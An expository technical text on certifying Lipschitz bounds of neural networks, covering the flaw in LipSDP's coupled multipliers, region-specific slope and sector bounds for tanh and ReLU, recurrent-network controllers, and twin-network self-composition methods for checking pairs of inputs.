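With the coupling multiplier T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, the product TW₀ is zero because the two entries of W₀ are equal, and W₁ᵀW₁ equals T. The matrix in LipSDP therefore has the blocks −ρ and −2T + T = −T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is negative semidefinite for every ρ > 0, so the program certifies any positive number as a Lipschitz bound.

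Without matrices, the mistake looks like this. The valid coupling constraint at a single input was s(2 − s) ≥ 0, with s = tanh z₂ − tanh z₁ and 2 = z₂ − z₁. Lemma 1 puts differences in place of both quantities. The difference between 2 at one input and 2 at the other is 0, so the constraint turns into

Δs(0 − Δs) ≥ 0.

This forces Δs = 0 and makes f constant. In fact f(0) is about 1.02 and f(3) is about −0.46.

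*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits LipSDP's diagonal condition into one small problem per layer. Solving each problem as a semidefinite program gives a bound of 1 for this network. A faster variant replaces the semidefinite programs with a formula for one weight per layer and gives a bound of √2.

| Method | Lipschitz bound for the two-neuron network |
|---|---|
| Product of weight norms | 2 |
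| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 |
| LipSDP with diagonal T | 1 |
| Exact constant | 0.933 |
| LipSDP with coupling (invalid) | any positive number |

The error has no upper limit. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true constant to about 933, but the coupled inequality still has a solution for every ρ > 0, with a T that is a million times larger.

Pauli and colleagues use the corrected inequality to train networks, alternating between steps that reduce the training error and semidefinite programs that limit the Lipschitz bound. They fix a diagonal T in advance because the inequality is not convex in the weights and T together. *LipKernel* instead parameterizes the weights of a convolutional network so that every choice of the free parameters satisfies the matrix inequality. An invalid multiplier would be especially harmful in training, because either method could then train a network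 to satisfy a certificate without limiting its sensitivity.

### The accuracy claims of 2019

LipSDP has three variants. LipSDP-Network gives a weight to every neuron and every pair of neurons, so the counterexamples apply to it. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer one per layer. These two variants use diagonal matrices T, and the derivation from two evaluations proves them correct.

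Most of the published comparisons use the two valid variants, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. On networks with five hidden layers, trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods, by Combettes and Pesquet and by Virmaux and Scaman. The timing tables cover only the two valid variants. For 3,000 neurons in one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 473. For 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, and LipSDP-Neuron then took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4. The product of the pieces' bounds is a valid bound for the whole network.

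One experiment did couple neurons. It used a network with random weights and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, coupled more and more random pairs, and recorded the bound and the computing time. The times are still valid, but the bounds are unproven, so the paper has no basis for describing LipSDP-Network as the most accurate variant. The paper doesn't specify which variant it used in the experiments on robust training, and the validity of those bounds depends on the variant.

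Fazlyab and colleagues also report that bounds with full coupling almost coincide with a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of all weight matrices. For one hidden layer this is ‖W₁W₀‖. Comparing the two could not have exposed the error. The function φ(z) = z has slopes in [0, 1] and also satisfies the coupled constraints. It turns the network into a linear map with Lipschitz constant ‖W₁W₀‖, so no bound from these constraints, valid or not, can fall below that number. In the two-neuron network, W₁W₀ = 0 and the coupled bound is also 0, although the true Lipschitz constant is 0.933.

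The naive lower bound is not even a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a particular network. Consider the ReLU network

f(x) = φ(x) − φ(−x) = x.

The network's Lipschitz constant is 1, but its weight matrices, W₀ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₁ = (1, −1), have the product W₁W₀ = 2. LipSDP with a diagonal T also gives a bound of 2. No method that uses only the slope restriction [0, 1] can prove a bound smaller than this product.

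This also weakens one claim about the valid variants. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that their bounds on the MNIST networks almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants, because LipSDP came close to the naive lower bound. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that LipSDP-Neuron gives nearly the tightest bound the slope restriction allows on those networks. The true constants could be well below both numbers.

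### How later papers state the condition

The preprint of the 2019 paper still has the coupled set in Lemma 1 and no erratum, so readers have to learn of the correction from other papers. In a footnote in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) call the lemma "actually incorrect" and say that T must be diagonal.

Xu and Sivaranjani also cite the counterexample, but they write that it shows the estimates from LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer to be valid, apparently because some words are missing from the sentence. The counterexample only refutes LipSDP-Network. The other two are valid because their multipliers are diagonal. The theorem that Xu and Sivaranjani use also has diagonal multipliers, so the slip does not affect their results.

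Two papers from 2025 state the condition correctly. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) requires a diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries for each layer. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) remarks that its theorem differs from the 2019 theorem because T is diagonal, which avoids the reported counterexamples. It keeps the symbol 𝒯ₙ for its set of multipliers, so 𝒯ₙ denotes a valid set in this paper but an invalid one in the 2019 paper.

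Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), reviews methods for computing Lipschitz bounds. Its passage on LipSDP does not repeat the coupling terms, but it credits the condition on T to the 2019 paper without mentioning the error there. Readers who look up 𝒯ₙ in that paper will find the coupled set.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes the slope restriction as a quadratic inequality over increments of the activation, and LipSDP as one large block-tridiagonal constraint, in which only the blocks on the diagonal and directly next to it can be nonzero. Coupling neurons in different layers would fill in other blocks, so this description is incompatible with LipSDP-Network. The same structure lets Xu and Sivaranjani work through a network layer by layer. They report speedups of up to several thousand times on deep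 networks, so giving up the invalid coupling has had a practical benefit.

The coupled set is valid when it describes values at a single input. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses it this way, as one of several sets of multipliers for ReLU. The matrices have 2n + 1 rows for n neurons: one for each neuron's input, one for each neuron's output, and one for the constant 1.

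### ReLU facts that fail for differences

None of the three facts that describe ReLU exactly at a single input holds for the differences between two inputs.

| At one input | For differences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| φ(x) ≥ 0 | Δφ can be negative | x = 0, y = 1: Δφ = −1 |
| φ(x) ≥ x | Δφ can be smaller than Δx | x = 1, y = −1: Δφ = 1, Δx = 2 |
| φ(x)(φ(x) − x) = 0 | Δφ(Δφ − Δx) ≤ 0 | x = 1, y = −1: the product is −1 |

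The product Δφ(Δφ − Δx) is zero when x and y have the same sign, since both points are then on the same straight part of the graph. When the signs are opposite, it equals −|xy|. For differences, only the slope restriction [0, 1] remains.

Mistaking this inequality for an equation happens not to change the bound that LipSDP computes. The S-procedure allows a weight λᵢ of either sign for an equation but requires λᵢ ≥ 0 for an inequality. LipSDP also requires its matrix to be negative semidefinite, so no diagonal entry can be positive. With α = 0 and β = 1, the diagonal entry for neuron i is −2λᵢ plus a nonnegative number, so λᵢ ≥ 0 in either case.

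Losing the signs is more serious. For two ReLU neurons at one input, φ(zᵢ)φ(zⱼ) ≥ 0. Suppose someone assumes the same for differences and analyses

f(x) = φ(x + 1) − φ(1 − x).

Between −1 and 1 both neurons are active and f(x) = 2x, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. Let u = Δx, and let a and b be the changes in the outputs of the two neurons. The slope restrictions are a(u − a) ≥ 0 and b(−u − b) ≥ 0. Adding the false constraint ab ≥ 0 gives

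u² − (a − b)² = 2a(u − a) + 2b(−u − b) + (u − a + b)² + 4ab ≥ 0,

which would prove a Lipschitz bound of 1. Going from x = −½ to x = ½ changes the two outputs by 1 and −1, so ab = −1 and the proof collapses.

The lost facts can also make a valid bound loose. The activation function MaxMin takes two numbers and returns the larger and the smaller. It never increases the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. One can write it with two ReLU neurons:

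max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + φ(x₁ − x₂),  min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − φ(x₂ − x₁).

Pauli and colleagues apply LipSDP's constraints to this form and get ρ = 2, a Lipschitz bound of √2. The two neurons receive opposite numbers, so ReLU never activates both at once. But the slope restriction allows both to have slope 1, as they would with φ(z) = z. Both outputs then equal x₁, so changing x₁ alone changes the output by √2 times as much.

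They obtain the correct value by treating MaxMin as a single function of two numbers, for which they use two facts. One is that sorting does not increase distances, so ‖Δφ‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖. The other is that sorting preserves the sum, so φ₁ + φ₂ = x₁ + x₂. This equation is linear, and subtracting it at two inputs gives another true equation,

Δφ₁ + Δφ₂ = Δx₁ + Δx₂.

Multipliers built from it do have entries that link different neurons, and they are valid for all pairs of inputs. The approach extends to GroupSort, which sorts larger groups of numbers. In tests, dropping some of the terms that come from the sum left the bounds unchanged, and the implementation omits them to save computing time.

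## Bounds that hold only on a region

LipSDP covers all inputs, so it must allow every tanh or ReLU neuron any slope between 0 and 1. Many verification problems concern only a small set of inputs, such as all images close to a given photograph. On such a set, each neuron receives values from a limited interval, where its activation function satisfies tighter inequalities than on the whole real line.

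Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to find these intervals. If the network's input lies in a box with centre c and half-widths r, the inputs to the first layer's activation functions lie within |W₀|r of W₀c + b₀, where |W₀| contains the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function maps the endpoints of each interval to the endpoints of its output interval, and the same calculation is then applied to the next layer. This calculation concerns one input at a time, even when a proof about pairs uses the result.

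### Sector and slope on an interval

On [−2, 2], the ratio tanh(x)/x falls from 1 near the origin to tanh(2)/2 ≈ 0.482 at the ends, while the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), falls from 1 to about 0.071. The graph is almost flat at x = 2, but the line from the origin to that point is fairly steep. The local sector bound is therefore much tighter than the local slope restriction.

| Interval | Local sector bound of tanh | Local slope restriction of tanh |
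|---|---|---|
| whole line | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [−2, 2] | [0.482, 1] | [0.071, 1] |
| [1, 3] | [0.332, 0.762] | [0.010, 0.420] |
| [2, 3] | [0.332, 0.482] | [0.010, 0.071] |

To see how much a proof gains, write a function in the sector [α, β] as

φ(x) = ½(α + β)x + ½(β − α)p, with |p| ≤ |x|.

The first term is linear, and p is the unknown part. The coefficient in the bound on p is 0.5 on the whole line, and the local sector on [−2, 2] reduces it to 0.259. In the corresponding bound for differences between two inputs, the local slope restriction reduces the coefficient only from 0.5 to 0.465. Restricting inputs to this region therefore removes almost half of the uncertainty for one input but only 7% for a pair.

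On the interval [1, 3], which does not contain the origin, the slope restriction no longer implies the sector bound. If it did, tanh(1) would be at most 0.420, but it is 0.762. On [2, 3], the sector and slope intervals do not overlap. The global proof does not apply to either region because it sets one end of a chord to 0, which is outside both. A local slope restriction gives a sector bound with the same limits if the interval contains 0 and φ(0) = 0. Without these conditions, it still gives the offset sector about any point of the interval.

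### A false bound from a local sector

Using the sector bound of tanh as a slope restriction is safe on the whole real line, but if the sector bound holds only on a region, this can give a false Lipschitz bound.

Take the two-neuron network from the previous section,

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5,

for x in [−1, 1]. With the pre-activations z₁ = −x − 1 and z₂ = −x + 1, the first neuron receives values in [−2, 0] and the second in [0, 2]. On both intervals tanh has the sector bound [0.482, 1] and the slope restriction [0.071, 1].

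The output contains the difference of the two activations. If their chords have slopes s₁ and s₂ between α and β, then

|Δf| = |s₂ − s₁| |Δx| ≤ (β − α)|Δx|.

LipSDP with the limits α and β proves the same bound. The slope restriction with these limits gives 0.929, which is the exact Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1] because f has a slope of that size at x = 1. The global slope restriction gives 1. Replacing the slope restriction with the sector bound gives 0.518. This is not a valid Lipschitz bound, because f falls by 0.559, from 1.023 to 0.464, as x goes from 0 to 1.

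### Staying in the region

In a feedforward network, one calculation of the intervals covers every input in the box. In a feedback loop, the state changes over time, and a local constraint can be used at step k only if the state is still in the region where the constraint holds. The proof therefore has to show that the state never leaves that region.

Consider an unstable system with a tanh controller and an external input d:

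x(k + 1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k)) + d(k).

Without external input, the sector bound on [−2, 2] gives

0.4 ≤ x(k + 1)/x(k) ≤ 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.482 ≈ 0.814 for x(k) ≠ 0.

The state shrinks at every step, so it stays in [−2, 2] and the bound still applies at the next step. Every trajectory that starts in this region tends to 0.

For two trajectories with the same input, the slope restriction on [−2, 2] allows the distance between them to grow by a factor of up to 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.071 ≈ 1.143 at each step. Under the constant input 0.375, the loop has resting points in this region at about 0.82 and 1.97, so two trajectories that start there stay apart forever. Using 0.482 as the lower slope would therefore give a false proof that the distance shrinks to at most 0.814 of its value at each step.

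On the smaller region [−1, 1], tanh has slopes of at least 0.420, so after each step the distance between the trajectories is at most 0.864 times what it was before. This holds only while both trajectories are in [−1, 1], and they can leave this region even while approaching each other. For example, if one trajectory starts at 0 and the other at 0.5, both with the constant input 0.5, the first reaches 0.5 after one step and so follows the second with a delay of one step. The distance between them falls from 0.5 to about 0.07 as they pass x = 1.3, then grows without limit.

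Limiting the external input d(k) fixes this. From any state in [−1, 1], the loop without external input moves to a state of size at most 0.591. If |d(k)| ≤ 0.4, both trajectories therefore remain in [−1, 1], and the distance between them shrinks at every step. The proof that the distance shrinks depends on the proof that each trajectory stays in [−1, 1].

A controller that only has to bring the state to one equilibrium does not need the second part. Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning with Safety and L² Stability Certificates for Boundary Control*, train a tanh network to stabilize a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes a quantity that spreads through space while it grows or decays. They keep a finite number of the equation's modes as the state and impose artificial limits on it. Interval arithmetic then gives a local sector bound for each neuron, valid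 while the state is within those limits. (Their first formula for the combined sector bound has the wrong sign, but the matrix form that follows it is correct.) Training reduces the network's difference from an expert controller and enlarges the set of initial states from which the system is certified to be stable.

### Local certificates for pairs

Hashemi and colleagues extended LipSDP to regions. Their local incremental constraint requires a quadratic inequality on differences to hold for every x in a set X and every y in a set Y. It gives the local slope restriction when X and Y are the same interval, and an offset sector when Y contains only one point. Shah and Cortés use the same definition, but in their lemma on activation functions both sets are the whole space.

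Hashemi and colleagues first find an interval for every neuron's input. They enclose each activation function between two lines and pass the result to the next layer as a box. For an increasing activation function, the resulting intervals are never tighter than those from interval arithmetic, because the lines lie outside the graph and every layer starts again from a box.

Each interval then gives the neuron its own slope limits αᵢ and βᵢ. For a smooth activation function, these are the lowest and highest values of the derivative on the interval, and the mean value theorem extends them to chords. For ReLU there are three cases:

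- If the input is never negative, every slope is 1.
- If the input is always negative, every slope is 0.
- If the input can have either sign, the slopes lie in [0, 1].

A linear matrix inequality with diagonal weights combines these constraints. For any two inputs in the original box, both values that a neuron receives lie in that neuron's interval, so the resulting bound holds for all pairs in the box.

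The intervals also make the proof depend on the biases. In a global incremental analysis the biases cancel, so the bound must hold for all possible biases. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* constructs ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer of d neurons in which changing only the biases raises the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to a value that grows at least in proportion to d.

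The same paper gives a small example of information that a global analysis misses even without biases. Let φ be ReLU and

y = φ(1000x),  z = φ(−1000y).

Since y is never negative, the second neuron never activates and z is always 0. The product of the weights gives a Lipschitz bound of 10⁶, and LipSDP cannot improve on it, because the slope restriction also allows φ(z) = z. Here, interval arithmetic shows that the second neuron's input is at most 0 for all x, so its slope and the Lipschitz constant are both 0. On large regions, however, the intervals usually become too wide to be informative.

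Hashemi and colleagues tested their method on a ReLU network for MNIST digits with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. They wanted the largest ε such that changing every pixel by up to ε cannot change the class of a given image. For this image the output has to move by at least ρ = 11.1427 to change the class. A change of ε in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of at most √784 ε = 28ε, so ε is safe if

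28 L(ε) ε ≤ ρ,

where L(ε) is the Lipschitz bound on the region of that size. A larger ε also enlarges the region on which L has to hold, so they searched for the balance point by bisection.

| Lipschitz bound | Value | Certified change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.3764 | 0.0277 |
| Local | 6.7529 | 0.0589 |

The local bound more than doubles the certified radius, but unlike the global bound, it has to be calculated again for each image. In tests on random tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the input box grew.

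They also applied the method to a feedback loop in which a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons imitates a predictive controller for an unstable system with two state variables. They found a matrix P for which V(x) = xᵀPx never increases in the box where both variables are between −0.669 and 0.669. The largest set V(x) ≤ c inside this box is an ellipse, and a trajectory that starts in it stays in it, so the local constraints remain valid.

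This stability claim compares x only with the equilibrium at 0, but the constraints on the neurons hold for all pairs in the box. The same matrix P therefore proves more than Hashemi and colleagues claim:

V(x(k + 1) − y(k + 1)) ≤ V(x(k) − y(k))

for any two trajectories in the ellipse. If only stability of the equilibrium matters, this is more than the proof needs, and offset sectors about the resting point might certify a larger region.

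### What tighter slope limits buy

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes local Lipschitz bounds with separate slope limits for each neuron. One of its results is that tighter limits never worsen the bound after optimizing the weights of the constraints. For an interval [α, 1] with 0 < α < 1, an identity shows why:

Δφ(Δx − Δφ) = [(Δφ − αΔx)(Δx − Δφ) + α(Δx − Δφ)²]/(1 − α).

The left side is the constraint for slopes in [0, 1]. The right side consists of the tighter constraint and a square, so dividing the neuron's weight by 1 − α turns any certificate that uses the wider interval into one that uses the narrower interval.

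Updating the slope limits but reusing the old constraint weights can loosen the bound, though it stays valid. For one neuron with both network weights equal to 1, slopes in [0, 1] and constraint weight T = 1, LipSDP gives ρ = 1. Raising the lower slope limit α to 0.9 while keeping T = 1 gives a looser bound, ρ = 1.81. Changing T to 10 brings ρ back to 1.

To handle regions, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses Clarke's version of the mean value theorem, which also covers functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks. If a scalar function g has Lipschitz constant L on a ball of radius δ, its values on the ball are within Lδ of its value at the centre. When g is the part of a network that computes a neuron's input, the Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on pairs, gives an interval for that input, and the interval limits the neuron's slopes.

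### Regional conditions for recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a state from one time step to the next, so engineers can train it as a model of a physical process and design a controller for the model. Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, want the controlled model to have incremental input-to-state stability. This means that the distance between two trajectories is bounded by the sum of two terms, one that depends on their initial distance and fades over time, and one that depends on how much their disturbances differ. This may be impossible to achieve for all states, so they also look for it on a region.

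Their activation functions σ are tanh and similar curves with slope 1 at the origin. They split σ(v) into v − q(v), where q is the deviation from a straight line. For a number h ≥ 1, the regional constraint is

Δq(Δv − hΔq) ≥ 0,

which limits the slopes of q to [0, 1/h] and those of σ to [1 − 1/h, 1]. If h = 1, this holds for all pairs. If h > 1, it holds when both values of v lie in an interval [−v̄, v̄], which shrinks towards the origin as h grows. Ravasio and colleagues compute v̄ numerically. For tanh there is a formula, because the slope of q is tanh²v:

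v̄ = artanh(1/√h).

The unstable loop with the tanh controller shows the trade-off between the tightness of a bound and the size of the region where it holds. Written in terms of q, the loop is x(k + 1) = 0.4x(k) + 0.8q(x(k)) + d(k), so each step multiplies the distance between two trajectories by at most 0.4 + 0.8/h.

| h | Slopes of tanh | Both states must stay within | Largest growth factor of the distance | Largest input that keeps them there |
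|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | no limit | 1.2 | no proof |
| 1.5 | [0.333, 1] | ±1.146 | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| 2 | [0.5, 1] | ±0.881 | 0.8 | 0.389 |
| 4 | [0.75, 1] | ±0.549 | 0.6 | 0.290 |
| 10 | [0.9, 1] | ±0.327 | 0.48 | 0.187 |

The proof works once h exceeds 4/3. Raising h further guarantees faster convergence, but for a smaller set of states and smaller inputs.

As h grows, q becomes negligible on the remaining region and the model becomes almost linear. This explains a general result of Ravasio and colleagues, that their main matrix inequality for the controller has a solution for some h if and only if the linear model without q is stabilizable by feedback. But the state must also stay inside the region despite the disturbances, so a solution to the main inequality may still be useless.

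The choice of set point also matters, because the region is always centred on v = 0 and must contain each neuron's resting input. A tanh neuron that rests at v = 2 needs h ≤ 1.076, so the regional constraint barely helps. The constraint also keeps the upper slope limit at 1, even though tanh has a much lower maximum slope on an interval such as [1, 3].

Nobody can measure the state of such a network directly, so Ravasio and colleagues estimate it with an observer, a copy of the model corrected with the measured output. The plant and the observer form a pair of trajectories, and the neuron inputs of both must stay in the region. Only the observer's values are known, so the design shrinks the region allowed to the observer by the largest possible effect of the estimation error and the disturbances.

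A fixed controller designed this way may work only close to its set point. To extend this range, Ravasio and colleagues use it inside a predictive controller, whose N-step plan only has to end in the small certified set. Where h > 1, the neuron inputs must also remain in the region throughout the plan, with a margin for errors. In simulations of a process that neutralizes acid, with a model of eight states and five tanh neurons, the predictive controller handled larger changes of set point than the fixed one. Increasing N from 3 to 10 extended the range further. Each plan took 0.34 seconds on average, well within the sampling time of 15 seconds.

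Ravasio, Abdulaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs*, write the same constraint with a lower slope limit λ = 1 − 1/h:

(Δv − Δσ)(Δσ − λΔv) ≥ 0.

Their lemma has λv where it should have λΔv. The printed version is false for tanh with λ = 0.5, v = 0.5 and Δv = 0.1, because its two factors, about 0.025 and −0.175, have opposite signs. The matrix form they use afterwards has the correct Δv.

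For this controller, the two points of the pair come from one trajectory at consecutive times. The system is described by the changes x(k) − x(k − 1) and the tracking error. When both are zero, the output is at its set point, so the controller doesn't require the steady state in advance. The slope restriction applies because the same neuron produces both points. Only one trajectory has to stay in the region. In the acid example, the controller removed the tracking error even with a constant disturbance of 0.15 pH on the output.

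To choose λ, they run the model on its training data and record how large each neuron's input becomes. They start with a region of about that size and raise λ only if the matrix inequality has no solution. Their observer again compares two trajectories, so both the plant and the observer must stay in its region.

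## Checking pairs with two copies of the network

A method that handles one input at a time can also check pairs if each pair is combined into a single input. A doubled network takes an input (x, x′), runs one copy of f on x and another on x′, and returns both outputs. Its kth weight matrix contains Wₖ twice, as diagonal blocks with zeros elsewhere, and its kth bias vector contains bₖ twice. A final linear layer can subtract the two outputs, so that the network computes f(x) − f(x′).

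Global robustness then holds exactly when the reachable set of the doubled network contains only safe outputs. The allowed inputs are the pairs (x, x′) in the given region with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, and the safe outputs are the vectors of size at most δ. Each pair is a single input to the doubled network, so one allowed input with an unsafe output refutes the property.

### Self-composition and 2-safety

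Computer scientists used this construction on programs before anyone applied it to networks. In *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) studied non-interference, the requirement that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. Showing a violation takes two runs with the same public inputs but different secret inputs, whose public outputs differ.

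Self-composition runs a program P followed by a copy P′ in which every variable has a new name. An ordinary verifier can then check that if every public variable l equals its copy l′ at the start of this combined program, every l also equals its l′ at the end, whatever values the secret variables have.

Terauchi and Aiken extended the method to all 2-safety properties, which they described as properties that one can refute by observing two finite executions. Clarkson and Schneider defined k-safety similarly, with at most k executions instead of two. They proved that a system has a k-safety property exactly when k copies of it, running in parallel, have a corresponding ordinary safety property.

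A Lipschitz bound is a 2-safety property, so it can be checked with two copies of the network. Checking convexity takes three copies, because a counterexample consists of two inputs and a point between them. For some properties, no fixed number of copies is enough. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits secrets into shares and must never output all the shares of a secret, however many there are.

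### Incremental constraints as couplings between twins

DeepSDP, the semidefinite program for reachable sets, can take the doubled network as it is. A network with n neurons becomes one with 2n neurons that all use the same φ, and the slope restriction holds for the chord between any two of them. Let neuron i receive zᵢ in the first copy and zᵢ′ in the second. For any two numbers a and b, let

q(a, b) = (φ(a) − φ(b) − α(a − b))(β(a − b) − φ(a) + φ(b)).

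The slope restriction [α, β] is the statement that q(a, b) ≥ 0 for all a and b. Coupling neuron i with its own twin in the other copy gives

q(zᵢ, zᵢ′) = (Δφᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≥ 0,

which is exactly the incremental constraint. The valid versions of LipSDP are therefore DeepSDP on the doubled network with only the twins coupled.

The other couplings, between neuron i and a different neuron j, are also valid. They can be within one copy, as in q(zᵢ, zⱼ), or across the copies, as in q(zᵢ, zⱼ′). But expressing them requires the full variables of both copies, because the differences between the copies do not determine the value of q. For ReLU with α = 0 and β = 1, if zᵢ = zᵢ′ = 1 and zⱼ = zⱼ′ = −1, both differences are zero and q(zᵢ, zⱼ) = 1. If all four variables are 1, the differences are still zero but q(zᵢ, zⱼ) = 0.

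No nonnegative combination of couplings avoids this problem. Suppose a sum of terms q with nonnegative weights depends only on the differences Δzᵢ and Δφᵢ. If both copies have the same values, zᵢ = zᵢ′ for every i, then all differences are zero, so the sum is the same for every choice of the zᵢ. It is 0 when all the zᵢ are equal, so it is 0 for every choice. Since no term is negative, every term with a positive weight must also be 0 for every choice of the zᵢ.

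The twin terms q(zᵢ, zᵢ′) pass this test, but a term that pairs neuron i with a different neuron j fails because it is positive whenever the chord between zᵢ and zⱼ has a slope strictly between α and β. Every continuous activation function that is not a straight line has such a chord, since the slope of a chord varies continuously with its endpoints and cannot jump from α to β. So only the twin terms can have positive weights. The same argument rules out the sector bounds of single neurons.

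With negative weights, other combinations of differences become possible. For slopes in [0, 1], multiplying out gives

(Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ − Δφᵢ + Δφⱼ)
= q(zᵢ, zᵢ′) + q(zⱼ, zⱼ′) + q(zᵢ, zⱼ) + q(zᵢ′, zⱼ′) − q(zᵢ, zⱼ′) − q(zᵢ′, zⱼ).

The left side is the invalid coupling term of the 2019 version of LipSDP. It consists of six valid terms, but two have weight −1, which the S-procedure does not allow for inequalities. In the ReLU counterexample to that version, five terms are 0 and the other, q(−1.5, 1) = 1.5, has weight −1, so the total is −1.5.

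### Which extra constraints can help

Giving both copies the same input also shows which constraints can contribute to a Lipschitz bound. An S-procedure proof writes ρ‖x − x′‖² − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² as a nonnegative combination of constraints plus a nonnegative remainder. At x = x′ the expression is 0 and none of the terms in the sum is negative, so every constraint with a positive weight must be 0 whenever the inputs are equal.

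Couplings between different neurons usually fail this test, and so do limits on the input, such as 1 − x² ≥ 0, whose left side is positive inside the region. Adding them to the doubled network's matrix inequality cannot lower a Lipschitz bound. Such a proof has to use information about a region in another way, for example through tighter slope limits for the twins.

Some facts about ReLU at one input do pass. The network f(x) = φ(x) − φ(−x) = x has the Lipschitz constant 1, but constraints on differences alone cannot prove a bound below 2. Let p = φ(x) and r = φ(−x). Multiplying out shows that

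(p − r − x)² + pr + (p − x)(r + x) = p(p − x) + r(r + x).

The right side is 0, because a ReLU's output equals either 0 or its input. The products pr and (p − x)(r + x) are nonnegative, because a ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least its input. The square is therefore 0, so f(x) = x. With these constraints in both copies, the semidefinite program can prove every Lipschitz bound above 1.

Global robustness leaves more room. Its goal, δ² − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ≥ 0, is strictly positive at x = x′, so couplings between different neurons can have positive weights. In the two-neuron tanh network, f(x) = s − 0.5, where s is the difference between the two activations and coupling them gives s(2 − s) ≥ 0. With s′ for the second copy,

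4 − (s − s′)² = 2s(2 − s) + 2s′(2 − s′) + (s + s′ − 2)² ≥ 0,

so two outputs never differ by more than 2. The twins alone prove |Δf| ≤ |Δx|, which for inputs up to 3 apart gives only 3. The largest true difference for such inputs is about 1.49.

Using both copies makes the problem take longer to solve. For m inputs and n neurons, the matrix grows from m + n rows to 2(m + n) + 1, including the constant. Solving time grows at least with the cube of the matrix size, so it increases by a factor of about eight or more. With 100 neurons in each copy, there are 19,900 possible couplings, of which only 100 are between twins. The biases also matter again, because zᵢ − zⱼ contains bᵢ − bⱼ, so changing a bias can invalidate the certificate.

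Symmetry removes some of the extra computation that the second copy requires. If the goal and the constraints stay the same when the copies trade places, one can average a certificate with its swapped version. The averaged matrix splits into two blocks, each about the size of the matrix for one copy, when it is written in the sums and differences of the two copies' variables.

### Linear programs with difference variables

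Published verifiers for pairs often use linear or mixed-integer programs instead of semidefinite ones. The solver Reluplex (2017) placed two copies of a network side by side and connected them only at the inputs and outputs. A mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each ReLU can solve this encoding exactly, but only for small networks.

Relaxing each copy separately is fast but loose. A linear relaxation allows each ReLU a range of outputs for a given input, and the two copies can choose opposite ends of that range even when their inputs are equal. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, therefore add variables for the differences Δz and Δφ at every hidden neuron. If Δz lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they require

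l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δφ ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

The slope restriction [0, 1] confines the point (Δz, Δφ) to two triangles that meet at the origin. These two lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains both triangles.

Their small example has two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLUs and a ReLU at the output. Each input may change by up to 0.1. One of their two methods solves the network piece by piece and passes only ranges from one piece to the next, while the other relaxes every ReLU.

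| Connections between the copies | Method | Range of the output difference |
|---|---|---|
| – | exact | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| inputs and outputs only | piece by piece | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| inputs and outputs only | linear relaxation | −2.85 to 1.5 |
| every neuron | piece by piece | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| every neuron | linear relaxation | −0.275 to 0.275 |

Wang and colleagues combine the two methods and keep some of the ReLUs exact. They tested the result on networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars, with input changes of up to 0.001. (The note under their results swaps the labels of the two exact methods, but the text identifies them correctly.)

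| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Wang and colleagues | Largest output change | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

Computing the certificate for an MNIST network with 5,824 hidden neurons took 3.5 hours. Its bounds were just under three times the largest changes that an attack found on images from the dataset, and the true maximum lies between the two.

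They also used a certified bound to check a cruise control system that estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. Changing each pixel by up to 2/255 alters the estimate by at most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives 0.1298, and the controller is safe with errors up to 0.14. However, 0.0730 is the worst error on a dataset, so the safety argument assumes that the ordinary error never exceeds it.

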